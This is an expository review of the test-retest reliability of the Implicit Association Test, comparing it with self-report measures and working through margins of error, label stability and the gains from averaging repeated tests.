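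Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, avoided this problem by pairing each indirect measure with a self-report measure of the same thing. Their two studies covered self-concept, racial attitudes and political attitudes. On average, scores correlated .54 over time for the indirect measures and .75 for self-report. Internal consistency was similar for both, so random noise within a session can't account for most of the gap. Many psychologists had expected indirect measures to be more stable, because they assumed these measures reflect the lasting effects of early experience.

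Pennington and colleagues had 150 British students take a race IAT and rate how warmly they felt towards White people and towards Black people, then repeat both after two to three weeks. The difference between the two warmth ratings had an absolute agreement of .70 between sessions, compared with .49 for the IAT. Like an IAT score, the warmth score is a difference between two measurements, so the reliability lost through subtraction is probably not the whole reason for the gap.

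Pennington and colleagues add a more general reason why laboratory tasks do poorly in retest studies. Experimenters favour tasks that produce a similar effect in nearly everyone, because such an effect is easy to detect in the group average. But when people hardly differ, even small errors change their ranking. A task can therefore reliably show that an effect exists without reliably showing who has more of it. In one finger-movement task, for example, people tend to copy a hand they see on the screen. Participants in one version were clearly slower when they had to make the opposite movement, but the size of this effect had a retest agreement of only .29.

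The empathy scales that the same students completed come closest to asking for moral verdicts, though none of these questionnaires does so directly. Scales made up of statements about the students' own character, such as often having tender feelings for less fortunate people, had agreements from .76 to .83. Agreement was lower when the students rated their concern for particular people in photographs, at .69 for distressing pictures and .56 for happy ones. A questionnaire about someone's character may therefore overstate how consistently they would judge individual cases.

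Atzeni and colleagues found the largest gap. Their self-esteem IAT correlated .30 between sessions, while the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a ten-item questionnaire, correlated .86. The students took the tests online, on their own computers, and did another task about themselves just before the second IAT but not before the first. This extra task may have lowered the IAT's correlation, but it also came before the second questionnaire, which still correlated .86 with the first.

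Natoli and Rodriguez found an exception when they measured problems with identity and relationships, such as often not knowing who one really is. In their IAT, people sorted whole statements from a short questionnaire as "impaired" or "not impaired". These were mixed with plainly true or false statements such as "I am looking at a computer screen". Over one week, the IAT scores correlated .38, while scores on a different, 80-item questionnaire correlated only .33. The 80-item questionnaire had an alpha of .94, so very high internal consistency does not guarantee stable scores for self-report either. In another research group's study, the same questionnaire had retest correlations of .81 to .91 over two weeks. The confidence interval around the .33 ends at .52, so the contrast probably comes from something about these students or the way they answered, rather than from sampling error.

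In a second sample, Natoli and Rodriguez compared their IAT with the short questionnaire that had supplied its statements, so the two measures were unusually close in content. Over two weeks, the questionnaire had higher test-retest reliability than the IAT (.66 against .48), but the sample had fewer than 50 people and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

| Study | Interval | Indirect measure | Self-report |
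|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, race | 2 to 6 weeks | .32 (IAT only) | .80 |
| Gawronski and colleagues, three subjects | two longitudinal studies | .54 | .75 |
| Pennington and colleagues, race | 2 to 3 weeks | .49 | .70 (warmth), .77 (preference) |
| Atzeni and colleagues, self-esteem | 1 week | .30 | .86 |
| Natoli and Rodriguez, personality problems | 1 week | .38 | .33 |
| Natoli and Rodriguez, personality problems | 2 weeks | .48 | .66 |

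The figures from Pennington and colleagues are absolute agreements and the others are correlations, but this makes almost no difference for their IAT or for the two race questions. Self-report was more reliable than the IAT in five of the six rows.

### Is self-report stable for the right reasons?

Anything that people repeat from one test to the next raises a retest correlation. An IAT score may repeat partly because the person's skill at switching between tasks stays the same. Questionnaire scores can repeat for other reasons, some of which could have a stronger effect than task-switching skill has on the IAT.

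Someone who remembers ticking "agree" a week ago can tick it again without reconsidering their attitude. A pattern of response times would be much harder to reproduce from memory. Atzeni and colleagues chose to repeat the IAT rather than another indirect measure, in which people rate how much they like each letter of the alphabet, partly because people could recall their letter ratings more easily.

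Repeating the same questions also raises the correlation between sessions even if people don't remember their earlier answers. Suppose a person reads one statement in an unusual way and therefore disagrees with it, although they agree with similar statements. They will probably read it the same way next time. Their answer counts as error within one session because it doesn't fit their other answers, but as stability across two sessions because they give it again.

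The Modern Racism Scale in Cunningham and colleagues' study shows signs of this. Its alphas at the first two sessions were .74 and .75. If alpha captured everything that repeats, and errors were independent, the expected correlation between the two sessions would be at most about .75, but it was .80. Across all six pairs of sessions, the average retest correlation was slightly higher than the average alpha, which is the opposite of the IAT's pattern. Some of what people repeated must have been specific to single statements. This could be a remembered answer, a habit of reading, or a real opinion about that one statement.

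Reusing the same material raises the test-retest reliability of an IAT less than that of a self-report scale, because the choice of faces and words hardly changes individual IAT scores. A fairer comparison would give people new but equivalent self-report questions at the second session, so that answers that depend on a question's exact wording would not count as agreement.

Third, people may repeat an impression they want to give. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that self-report might be more stable because people believe they ought to be consistent, more than because they actually are. Someone who has decided to appear unprejudiced can give answers that fit that impression every time, whatever they feel.

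A high retest figure can depend on a few people's answers, as it does for Pennington and colleagues' question about racial preference. The question had three possible answers, with "no preference" in the middle. The average answer was 2.04 and the standard deviation 0.31, so about nine in ten of the 144 students must have chosen the middle. The agreement of .77 therefore depends on whether the 14 or so who expressed a preference did so again. The other students may have had no preference, or they may have given the most acceptable answer both times, and the retest can't distinguish these cases.

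It is hard to estimate how much of the gap these influences explain. In the studies by Gawronski and colleagues, these influences would have to contribute 21% of the variance in self-report scores to explain the whole gap, assuming nothing similar raised the figure for the indirect measures. A contribution that large is possible.

Two findings suggest that they are not the whole explanation. Memory for particular answers should fade, and if it were producing the correlations, they should fall too. But the Modern Racism Scale's average correlation fell only from .83 at two weeks to .78 at four and .76 at six. This evidence is limited because the students answered the same questions at every session in between, which could have refreshed their memory. The small decline also doesn't rule out a steady wish to appear unprejudiced, since that would not fade.

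The other finding comes from Atzeni and colleagues, who also measured something that people could not reproduce by remembering their answers. In their matching task, students learned that, for example, a square stood for themselves and a triangle for a stranger. Most people then confirm their own shape faster than the stranger's. Students who scored higher on the self-esteem questionnaire tended to have a larger advantage for their own shape, with a correlation of .28 when both were measured in the same session. Between different sessions, the correlations were .32, .35 and .12. The IAT's correlations with the same advantage were all below .10. If questionnaire scores were stable only because people remembered their answers, the scores should not have predicted response times in a different task. The correlations are modest, and they are not evidence about racial attitudes, where people have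 more reason to manage their answers.

Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead Long Live the IAT*, largely accepts that the IAT's retest reliability is modest, but objects to judging it by the standards of intelligence tests or clinical diagnosis. His objection is reasonable when researchers study the average attitudes of groups. It is weaker against the comparison with self-report, because researchers often use both kinds of measure for the same purpose. Most of the evidence here suggests that a questionnaire is more likely than the IAT to give the same score again. Whether that score is also closer to the person's attitude depends on the topic and on how much the person has to gain by giving a particular answer.

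## Deciding whether changed scores are noise or real change

The IAT's average reliability is .80 within a sitting and .50 across sittings, which suggests a rough division of the variance in a single score. About 50% carries over to another occasion. Another 30% (.80 − .50) is consistent within one sitting but does not carry over to the next. The remaining 20% is noise even within the sitting.

Latent state-trait theory, an extension of classical test theory, names these parts. *Level-specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state-trait theory* explains that the lasting part is the trait and the part tied to one sitting is the state residual, which covers the situation and the person's reaction to it. The theory calls the trait's share of the variance consistency and the state residual's share occasion-specificity.

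The split is rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies. Cunningham and colleagues tested the same students in four sessions, and their results suggest about 36% stable variance, 42% tied to the occasion and 22% noise. In *Applying the latent state-trait analysis to decompose state, trait, and error components*, Dentale, Vecchione and colleagues tested 95 people on five occasions with a self-esteem IAT and found similar amounts of trait and state variance.

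The subtraction also doesn't show what the 30% is. It could be a real change in how people felt about the subject that day, or a way of doing the task that they used for only one run.

### A stable attitude behind noisy scores

Connor and Evers (2020) argue in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that implicit bias belongs to individuals and that the tests measure it with a lot of error. On this view, two scores from the same person differ mainly because of measurement error.

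Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2023), in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, gave 960 people several IATs each, either in one session or across several. They estimated that half of the variance in IAT scores reflects differences between individuals, which agrees well with the average retest correlation. Combining several IATs also roughly doubled the variance shared with self-report measures, as expected if averaging removes noise and the remaining score reflects an attitude.

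The longest follow-up also suggests that the part of an IAT score that repeats from one test to the next is very stable. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021), by the prominent IAT critic Ulrich Schimmack, discusses a study by Onyeador and colleagues in which more than 3,000 medical students took a race IAT in their first year, their fourth year and their second year of residency. Scores correlated .37 and .40 between consecutive tests and .40 between the first and last, six years apart. If attitudes had drifted slowly, the six-year correlation would have been the lowest.

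The students also rated how warmly they felt towards each group. If their attitudes had changed between tests, their IAT scores and ratings should have changed together, and so correlated more strongly when taken on the same occasion than when taken years apart. The average correlations were .20 on the same occasion and .18 years apart. Schimmack concludes that racial attitudes vary very little between occasions. But the comparison would miss a change in quick reactions that didn't affect considered ratings, and many psychologists expect the IAT to detect such changes.

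### Scores that depend on the situation

*The Bias of Crowds* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2017) offers a different explanation. It suggests that IAT scores depend on which associations come to mind at the moment of testing, and that a person's surroundings strongly influence which ones do. A person's score would then change from day to day, while the average for a place would stay the same because the surroundings there stayed the same.

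The main evidence in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (2021) comes from an experiment on 18 college campuses. Nine treatments lowered implicit bias in an immediate test, but none of the effects lasted until the follow-up. Individual scores correlated only .25 between the two tests, while campus averages correlated .72.

Connor and Evers replied that averaging does this to any noisy measure, because errors cancel out in a large group. A simple model shows how far this goes. Let B be the share of the variance in single scores that lies between campuses, S the share due to stable differences between people on the same campus, and n the number of people per campus. If the campuses themselves don't change, individual scores correlate B + S between tests, and campus averages correlate

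(B + S/n) / (B + (1 − B)/n).

Suppose 2% of the variance lies between campuses, S is 23%, and each campus has 100 participants. Individual scores then correlate .25, but campus averages correlate .0223 / .0298, or .75. Even this small difference between campuses can produce figures like those in the experiment.

The formula also shows that averaging makes scores much more stable only when the groups differ. If researchers assign people to groups at random, B is zero and the averages correlate at S, hardly better than single scores. When Payne and colleagues reshuffled the participants into random "campuses", the high correlation disappeared, so the real campuses did differ. That could be because of something about the place or because different people enrol there, and stable averages fit both explanations equally well.

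Connor and Evers tried to show that individuals were responsible for the stability of campus averages. They removed the highest scorers from high-bias campuses and the lowest scorers from low-bias ones, and the averages became less stable. Payne and colleagues reply that a stable place can keep a person's score stable. For example, a student who walks past a Confederate monument on the way to every class might score higher on both tests because of it. This is a fair reply, but it means neither analysis separates the effects of people from the effects of places.

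The same difficulty affects the evidence from history. Slides at the National Academies, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, report that areas where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 have higher average IAT scores today, with a correlation of .37 for counties and .64 for states. This is good evidence that the averages are more than noise, but it doesn't show that residents would score differently if they moved.

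Connor and Evers also found that average scores on the Project Implicit website, where anyone can take an IAT, differ by day of the week, and are highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays. The weekday averages had a retest correlation of .95, although the day explained only 0.01% of the variance in individual scores, compared with 6% for a person's previous score. They meant this as a warning against judging how much a cause matters by how stable its averages are. Payne and colleagues don't find the result absurd, since a small weekday effect could matter across a whole country. They also narrow the disagreement considerably by saying that they never meant to claim more variance between situations than between people, only that the variance between situations is more reliable.

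They argue, more usefully for reliability, that the meaning of a low retest correlation depends on what the test is for. Changing scores are a fault in a test of a lasting trait, but a test of a passing state should produce them. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, likewise attribute unstable scores to an interaction between the person and the situation, though they accept that low stability is a serious challenge for indirect measures. This interpretation is hard to refute unless somebody says in advance which situations should change a score, and by how much.

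### Samples in which people hardly differ

A retest correlation can also be low because the people in a sample are too similar. Pennington and colleagues describe a conflict between what makes a task good for experiments and what makes it good at ranking people. Hedge and colleagues (2018) named this conflict the "reliability paradox".

Small differences between people explain low correlations on the IAT better than they explain the gap between its internal consistency of .80 and its retest correlation of .50. If people hardly differed at all, the two halves of a single test would not agree either. An internal consistency of .80 means that people differ a lot within a sitting, but the differences that last from one sitting to the next may be too small to produce a high retest correlation.

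Suppose D scores have a variance of 0.09, of which 0.045 comes from stable differences between people, 0.027 from the occasion and 0.018 from noise. The table shows what happens when the variance from stable differences is smaller or larger and the other two parts stay the same.

| Stable variance | Internal consistency | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0225 (half) | .73 | .33 |
| 0.045 | .80 | .50 |
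| 0.09 (double) | .87 | .67 |

The retest correlation changes much more than the internal consistency. A study might therefore find a retest correlation of .33 because its participants had similar attitudes, even if its procedure was sound. Brownstein and colleagues note that scores are particularly unstable for racial attitudes, and a narrow range of lasting attitudes could be one reason. Researchers can check this by reporting the size of the errors in D units along with the correlation, because the errors should stay about the same in a more varied sample.

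### Which parts of the performance repeat

An IAT score reflects associations as well as other things, such as how well people keep track of the keys. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes...*, tried to measure how stable each component is. They combined six datasets covering 2,036 people who had taken the race IAT twice, at intervals from a few minutes to two years. They used two models to analyse whether key presses were correct or wrong, and ignored response times.

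The simpler model, the process dissociation procedure, has two kinds of parameter. The control parameter is the probability that a person works out the right key. When they don't, their automatic reaction to the face determines which key they press, and the automatic parameter is the probability that this reaction is positive. A positive reaction to a White face leads to the right key when White faces share a key with good words, and to the wrong key when they share one with bad words.

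A standard IAT shows about 15 White faces under each pairing. If someone makes one mistake under the first pairing and three under the second, the model's equations give

control = 1 − (1/15 + 3/15) = .73

automatic = 3 / (1 + 3) = .75.

One more mistake under the first pairing would lower control to .67 but the automatic parameter to .60. The automatic parameter is bound to be noisy because it depends on a handful of mistakes. Elder and colleagues stabilized each person's estimates using data from the rest of the sample, but this can't replace missing data about the individual.

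The other model, the Quad model, separates more processes. Its version of control is called detection. Two association parameters measure how often "White" activates "good" and "Black" activates "bad". The overcoming bias parameter is the chance that a person holds back an association that conflicts with the right answer, and a guessing parameter covers the rest.

Elder and colleagues used a simulation to check how precisely the models estimate their parameters. They generated artificial answers from the parameters estimated for real participants, refitted the models to those answers, and correlated the new parameters with the original ones. They called a correlation above .70 acceptable and a retest reliability of at least .40 fair.

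| Parameter | Simulation check | Retest figure to expect without any change | Actual retest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | .87 | .76 | .52 |
| Control (four parameters) | .80 to .82 | .64 to .67 | .44 to .49 |
| Association, White and good | .59 | .35 | .32 |
| Association, Black and bad | .59 | .35 | .10 |
| Automatic, White faces | .49 | .24 | .23 |
| Automatic, Black faces | .46 | .21 | .23 |
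| Overcoming bias | .26 | .07 | .16 |
| Guessing | .17 | .03 | .01 |

Only the accuracy parameters, detection and control, passed both thresholds. Elder and colleagues conclude that accuracy is fairly stable within a person, while associations either change with the context or are stable but measured with much noise. If so, a person's results are similar from one IAT to the next partly because their skill at sorting is stable.

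The third column helps to choose between the article's two readings, though it does not come from the article. In the simulation, the original parameters are the truth, so the check correlates one noisy estimate with the true values. A retest correlates two noisy estimates, and if the true values haven't changed, that correlation is roughly the square of the first. By this standard, three of the four association and automatic parameters repeated about as well as their noise allows. They look like stable quantities that the models measure badly. The accuracy parameters had higher retest correlations but fell further short of what their noise allows.

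The largest dataset, from 1,240 people who took both tests in one browser session on the Project Implicit website, shows a different pattern. The simulation check gave .78 to .83 for the association parameters, so stable associations should have produced retest figures above .60, but the actual figures were .10 to .14. Something had changed between the tests, and Elder and colleagues took this as evidence that context matters. But these people's context had barely changed. Their results may have differed because of practice, because the pairings came in the other order, or because they were trying for a different result.

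The simulation check can't distinguish these possibilities. It measures only the noise from a limited number of trials, and it assumes that the model describes people correctly. A habit someone keeps up for one run, such as slowing down to avoid mistakes, would count as part of that person's true parameters. The squared figures are also approximate, because steadying the estimates makes the simulated people more alike than the real ones, particularly in small samples, which can lower the check's result. A large shortfall is therefore evidence that something changed between the tests, but other evidence is needed to show whether the attitude changed.

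### Designs that would separate the explanations

Most retest studies give one IAT per sitting. They can't tell an influence that lasts all day from one that lasts a single run, because every new day also brings a new run. A researcher who gives several complete IATs at each sitting can compare three correlations. With the average figures for the IAT, the two possibilities would look like this:

| The 30% comes from | Halves of one run (corrected for length) | Two runs in one sitting | Two runs on different days |
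|---|---|---|---|
| the day | .80 | .80 | .50 |
| the single run | .80 | .50 | .50 |

The evidence so far suggests that a good part of the 30% comes from the single run. In Williams and Steele's study, adults' scores from two runs only minutes apart correlated at just .33. The browser sessions in Elder and colleagues' data also support this explanation. *Implicit Association Test: Separating Transsituationally Stable and Variable Components of Attitudes toward Gay Men* reports two experiments, one that repeated the test after a week and one that repeated it immediately. Internal consistency was excellent, but scores still showed considerable unexplained variation between the two measurements.

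Three IATs at each of four sittings would be enough to estimate separately how much of a score is stable, how much depends on the day, how much depends on the run, and how much is noise. Balancing the order of the pairings across runs would keep an order effect from being mistaken for an attitude. Including other indirect measures of the same attitude would also help. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* illustrates why with 24 mental tasks, each given twice. If people do better or worse than usual on many tasks at once, the cause is their state that day, while a change on one task alone more likely comes from that task. Similarly, a real change in attitude should appear in both the IAT and evaluative priming on the same day.

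Even this design would not explain why part of a score varies from day to day. To test whether situations matter, researchers have to change them on purpose. The same people could take the IAT several times in each of two settings, in random order. If scores depend on the setting, two tests in the same setting should correlate more strongly than two tests in different settings, and the average should change as people move between them. The campus experiment showed that a deliberate treatment can briefly shift the average, but not that ordinary differences between days are large enough to explain why individual scores change. A study of people who move house could test the claim about places. If the claim is right, their scores should move toward the average of their new surroundings.

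### Is the stable part an attitude?

All these designs identify the part of a score that repeats, but a lasting quirk in how someone does the task repeats too. This is Schimmack's main objection to treating the stable variance as a measure of attitudes. *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post on his blog Replication Index, compares the problem to two thermometers lying in the sun. They agree better with each other than with a thermometer in the shade, but the sun has distorted both readings.

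The blog's *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham* (2020) estimates that at most 20% of the variance in the race IAT is valid, and nearly all of that overlaps with self-report. Chequer and Quinn (2021), in *More Error than Implicit Attitude*, reached a similar estimate from four IATs. They attributed under 20% of the variance to the attitude, about 30% to the method and over 50% to random error. On these figures, more than half of the stable variance could come from the method.

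Schimmack's argument rests partly on comparing methods. If the IAT and evaluative priming both measured an implicit attitude that questionnaires miss, they should correlate more strongly with each other than with self-report. For race, the IAT correlated .24 with priming and .31 with self-ratings. For political orientation, the correlations were .38 and .63. Priming's low reliability partly explains its weaker correlations with the IAT. With typical reliabilities of .80 for the IAT and .53 for priming, correcting for random error would raise the .24 to about .37. That is still only close to the correlation with self-ratings, and it should be clearly higher if the two tests measured a separate implicit attitude.

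Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham reply in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure of Automatic Cognition?* (2021) that Schimmack's results fit several existing theories, and that correlations between methods are only one kind of evidence for validity. They also argue that attitudes arise from an interaction between people and situations, so a valid test need not give stable scores. Schimmack answers that some of them had earlier described attitudes as relatively stable, and that telling website visitors about their bias would make little sense if the score reflected only the moment of testing. The six-year data support Schimmack on stability, at least for the part of the IAT that overlaps with warmth ratings.

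In *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* (2021), Vianello and Bar-Anan, who had collected the data that Schimmack reanalysed, object to his statistical model. They show that different modelling choices, which they justify from theory, lead to different conclusions. For example, in their model, the factor behind the indirect measures predicted how people had voted with a coefficient of .66, and the factor behind self-report did so with a coefficient of only .10. In Schimmack's model of the same data, the coefficients were .11 and .71.

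Schimmack defends his model as simpler and a better fit to the data. But the two political factors correlated at about .9, so it is hard to tell from the data which one predicts votes, and modest changes to a model can shift the predictive effect from one to the other. The exact figure of 20% is therefore less certain than the objection behind it. A retest correlation of .50 limits how much of a single score can reflect a lasting attitude, and the actual share could be much smaller.

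## Reading one person's score and deciding how often to repeat the test

A reliability of .50 describes a group of people. To estimate how far one person's D score of 0.35 is likely to be from their average over many sittings, a researcher has to convert that reliability into D units.

### The margin of error around one score

Error's share of the variance in scores is 1 minus the reliability. Multiplying this share by the variance of the scores gives the variance of the errors, and the square root of that is the typical size of an error:

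standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability).

SD here is the standard deviation of D scores across people, not of the response times used to compute one person's D score. With an SD of 0.40 and a reliability of .50, the standard error of measurement is 0.40 × 0.71 = 0.28. If errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 0.55, of zero. A score of 0.35 therefore has a 95% band from −0.20 to 0.90.

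Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, list the cut-offs that Project Implicit has used to label scores: 0.15 for a slight preference, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one. The band around a score of 0.35 runs from a slight preference for Black people, through no preference, to a strong preference for White people.

The 0.40 is only an example. The SD of D scores is rarely above 0.5, according to Ratliff and Smith's *Lessons from Two Decades of Project Implicit* (2024), as quoted in the Replication Index post *Project Implicit* (2026). The table shows the margin for three SDs, first with the IAT's average retest correlation and then with its average alpha.

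| SD of D scores | Margin with retest correlation of .50 | Margin with alpha of .80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | ±0.42 | ±0.26 |
| 0.40 | ±0.55 | ±0.35 |
| 0.50 | ±0.69 | ±0.44 |

Using alpha instead of the retest figure makes the band 37% narrower. The band around a score of 0.35 then runs from 0.00 to 0.70, which seems to rule out a preference for Black people, but it only shows where the score would have settled if the same sitting had gone on much longer. Estimating what the person is usually like requires the retest figure.

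A band for the attitude itself would be wider still, because some of the consistency between repeated scores may come from the test's method. Cummins and Hussey cite a calculation by Schimmack, who replaced the test's reliability in the formula with an estimate of its validity. This gave a D score of 0.30 a band from −0.51 to 1.11.

When two scores are compared, each has its own error, which multiplies the margin of error by √2. With an SD of 0.40 and a reliability of .50, two scores have to differ by 0.78 before the difference is clearly more than noise. Someone who scored 0.35 before a course on bias would need a score below −0.43 afterwards to show that they personally had changed. The same threshold applies when comparing two people, and only about one random pair in six differs by that much.

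The band also ignores how other people score, although an extreme result is more likely than an average one to owe something to luck. Classical test theory allows for this by moving the estimate towards the group mean:

estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (score − group mean).

If the group mean is 0.36, close to the one Pennington and colleagues found, a person who scores 0.65 has an estimated true score of about 0.50, so the label "strong" probably overstates their usual result. For a person who scores zero, the estimate is 0.18. The margin around these estimates is ±0.39, compared with ±0.55 around the raw score. The estimate is statistically a better guess than the raw score, but a visitor to a website might reasonably object to a result that depends on strangers' scores.

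### How many people would get a different result

Another way to read a retest correlation is to count how many people would change sides. If scores at both sittings follow a normal distribution, the share of people who are above the group median once and below it the other time is

share who change sides = arccos(retest correlation) / 180°.

The arccosine of .50 is 60°, a third of 180°, so with a correlation of .50 one person in three moves to the other side of the average on the second test. With a correlation of zero, it would be one in two. The share is 23% at .75 and 14% even at .90.

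Many of the people whose scores cross the median on a retest started near it, but not all. At a retest correlation of .50, someone who scores one standard deviation above the median has a 28% chance of scoring below it next time. At two standard deviations above, the chance is still 12%.

Both scores in this comparison contain error. A single score correlates more strongly with the person's own long-run average, at √.50, or .71. The formula then gives 45° / 180°, so one person in four scores on the opposite side of the median from their long-run average. Replication Index gives the example of an intelligence test that correlates .6 with true intelligence, and says that 20% of people whose true score is above average would be told they are below it. If scores are normally distributed, the figure should be about 30%.

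Labels change more often than sides of the median, because there are more of them. Suppose D scores have a mean of 0.36 and an SD of 0.40, and a person scores 0.50, which counts as a moderate preference for White people. With a retest correlation of .50, their chances at the next sitting are:

| Next result | Chance |
|---|---|
| strong preference for White people | 26% |
| moderate preference for White people | 33% |
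| slight preference for White people | 20% |
| little or no preference | 16% |
| any preference for Black people | 5% |

So two people in three with this score would get a different label. These figures assume that the group mean stays the same.

### Margins from one person's own key presses

The standard error of measurement gives everyone the same margin of error, although some people respond much more erratically than others. Cummins and Hussey therefore calculated a separate interval for each person by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of trials at random from the person's trials, allowing repeats, and computed a score from it. They did this 2,000 times. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much the person's score depends on which trials happened to go well.

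Cummins and Hussey used data from six indirect measures on race, politics or self-esteem, each taken by between 6,000 and 7,300 visitors to the Project Implicit website. To compare the measures, they gave them all the same kind of score. For the IAT, this score is the probability that a randomly chosen response under one pairing is slower than a randomly chosen response under the other, so 0.50 means no difference. It correlates .88 with the D score.

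They then asked how many people's intervals excluded 0.50, and how often each measure could tell two people apart. The IAT did best on both, so the table shows how many percentage points the other measures fell below it.

| Measure | Typical width of interval (scale 0 to 1) | People distinguishable from neutral | Pairs of people distinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | 0.21 | – | – |
| Brief IAT | 0.20 | 12 points fewer | 14 points fewer |
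| IAT with a single target category | 0.17 | 30 points fewer | 19 points fewer |
| Affect misattribution procedure | 0.28 | 49 points fewer | 30 points fewer |
| Go/no-go association task | 0.19 | 57 points fewer | 43 points fewer |
| Evaluative priming | 0.17 | 58 points fewer | 42 points fewer |

A narrow interval is not enough to make a measure useful for individuals. Evaluative priming has narrower intervals than the IAT, but most people's scores are so close to neutral and to each other that the intervals rarely distinguish them from either. The affect misattribution procedure is about as reliable as the IAT by the usual group figures, but it is much worse at distinguishing individual scores.

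For the race IAT, Cummins and Hussey also gave intervals in D units at each of the cut-offs:

| D score | Label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | slight | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | strong | 0.36 to 0.94 |

The first of these intervals follows almost entirely from the number of trials. Let s be the standard deviation of a person's response times. Each short block has 20 trials, so the difference between the two blocks' average response times has a variance of s²/20 + s²/20 = s²/10. Dividing the difference by s gives the first quotient, which has a variance of 0.10. The long blocks have 40 trials each, so the second quotient has a variance of 0.05. D is the average of the two quotients, so its variance is (0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.0375. The square root is 0.194, and 1.96 times that is 0.38, the margin in the table.

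Cummins and Hussey conclude that a score has to reach about 0.35 before it reliably shows that a person has any bias. This threshold is too low to show a lasting attitude, because their bootstrap resamples trials from one sitting and so, like alpha, misses variation between sittings. At a score of 0.35, the bootstrap gives a margin of ±0.33, close to the ±0.35 that alpha gives with an SD of 0.40. Using the retest correlation instead of alpha would raise the threshold to 0.55.

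They also calculated how narrow the intervals would have to be to separate adjacent labels. Separating "moderate" from "strong" takes a margin of ±0.30, "slight" from "moderate" ±0.20, and "none" from "slight" ±0.15. The narrowest interval in the table, ±0.29 at 0.65, is just narrow enough to separate "moderate" from "strong", and only for a single sitting.

### Averaging several tests

The most direct remedy is to test the same person several times and average the scores. The average keeps the variance of true scores, but if errors are independent, k tests divide the error variance by k. This gives the general form of the Spearman-Brown formula:

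reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one test. For two tests it becomes the correction for split halves. The table starts from r = .50 and an SD of 0.40 for single scores. Its last column shows how many people would change sides of the median if they repeated the whole set of tests.

| Tests averaged | Reliability | 95% margin | People who change sides |
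|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | ±0.55 | 33% |
| 2 | .67 | ±0.39 | 27% |
| 3 | .75 | ±0.32 | 23% |
| 4 | .80 | ±0.28 | 20% |
| 8 | .89 | ±0.20 | 15% |
| 9 | .90 | ±0.18 | 14% |

The first few repetitions help most, and how many a person needs depends on what they want to find out. Four tests are enough to tell a strong preference from a moderate one, eight to tell a moderate preference from a slight one, and 14 to tell a slight preference from none. A common rule of thumb is that a score should have a reliability of .90 before anyone uses it to make an important decision about an individual. Reaching that takes nine tests, or 45 to 90 minutes of sorting faces and words.

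Data from Lindgren and others agree with the formula. The same people took eight IATs over two years, and Greenwald and colleagues report that the average of the eight had a reliability of .89. They consider this more than sufficient for reading one person's score. A direct check of the formula would need a second set of eight tests. If the .89 comes from the correlations among the original eight, the match with the formula only shows that these tests correlated about .50 with each other. That is still useful, because it means the usual retest correlation held up over two years of repeated testing.

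Greenwald and colleagues compare repeating the test to repeating a blood pressure reading. Hypertension researchers routinely take two or more readings per person in a session because a single reading is too variable. The comparison is fair with respect to noise. But psychologists have no independent standard for an implicit attitude, whereas doctors can check a pressure cuff against a sensor inside an artery. Averaging IAT scores could therefore produce a very precise measurement of something other than the implicit attitude.

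Scores from a single session also share whatever was unusual about that day. If the 30% of variance that is consistent only within a sitting is specific to each run of the test, four tests in one afternoon have a reliability of .80, as in the table. If it is shared by all tests taken that day, their reliability is only .59, and adding more tests that afternoon could not raise it above .63. The evidence somewhat favors the first explanation, but spreading the tests over several days is safer.

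Making one test longer is a poor substitute for repeating it. Cummins and Hussey mention extra trials as the simplest way to get more precise scores, and these would narrow their intervals. But extra trials reduce only the 20% of the variance that is noise within the sitting. With an SD of 0.40, even a single test with unlimited trials would leave a margin of ±0.43 around the person's usual score.

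Repeating the test doesn't by itself average out the effects of block order and practice. A researcher can deal with block order by alternating which pairing comes first. Practice moves scores towards zero, according to Project Implicit's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An average of nine tests may therefore be closer to zero than the person's first score without any change in attitude, and cut-offs chosen for first-time visitors would then be too strict.

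When Carpenter and colleagues averaged several IATs, the variance shared with self-report roughly doubled. A doubling would raise a correlation of .30, for example, to .42, because shared variance is the correlation squared. Shared variance grows in proportion to reliability, which can at most double, from .50 for a single test to 1, and averaging four tests should raise it by only 60%. The single tests in their studies may have had a reliability below .50, or the gain may have been somewhat less than double. Either way, much of what was left after removing noise was something people could also report when asked.

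### What a reliability of .50 is good enough for

Greenwald and colleagues consider a reliability of .50 adequate for comparing group means and for correlating IAT scores with other measures, but not for diagnosing an individual from one test.

In a group mean, the errors of different people largely cancel. With an SD of 0.40, the mean of 100 people has a margin of ±0.08. Half of the variance in single scores is error, so an error-free test would need 50 people for the same margin. A researcher can make up for the low reliability by recruiting twice as many participants. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which individual scores on a race IAT correlated only .44 over two months, but the group mean, which started at 0.42, moved by no more than 0.02.

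Detecting a correlation takes a larger sample for the same reason. Suppose an attitude correlates .30 with an outcome measured without error. A single IAT with a reliability of .50 would lower the observed correlation to .30 × √.50 = .21. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a study would then need about 172 people instead of 85, or about 129 if each person took two IATs. Greenwald and colleagues recommend repeating the IAT in correlational studies.

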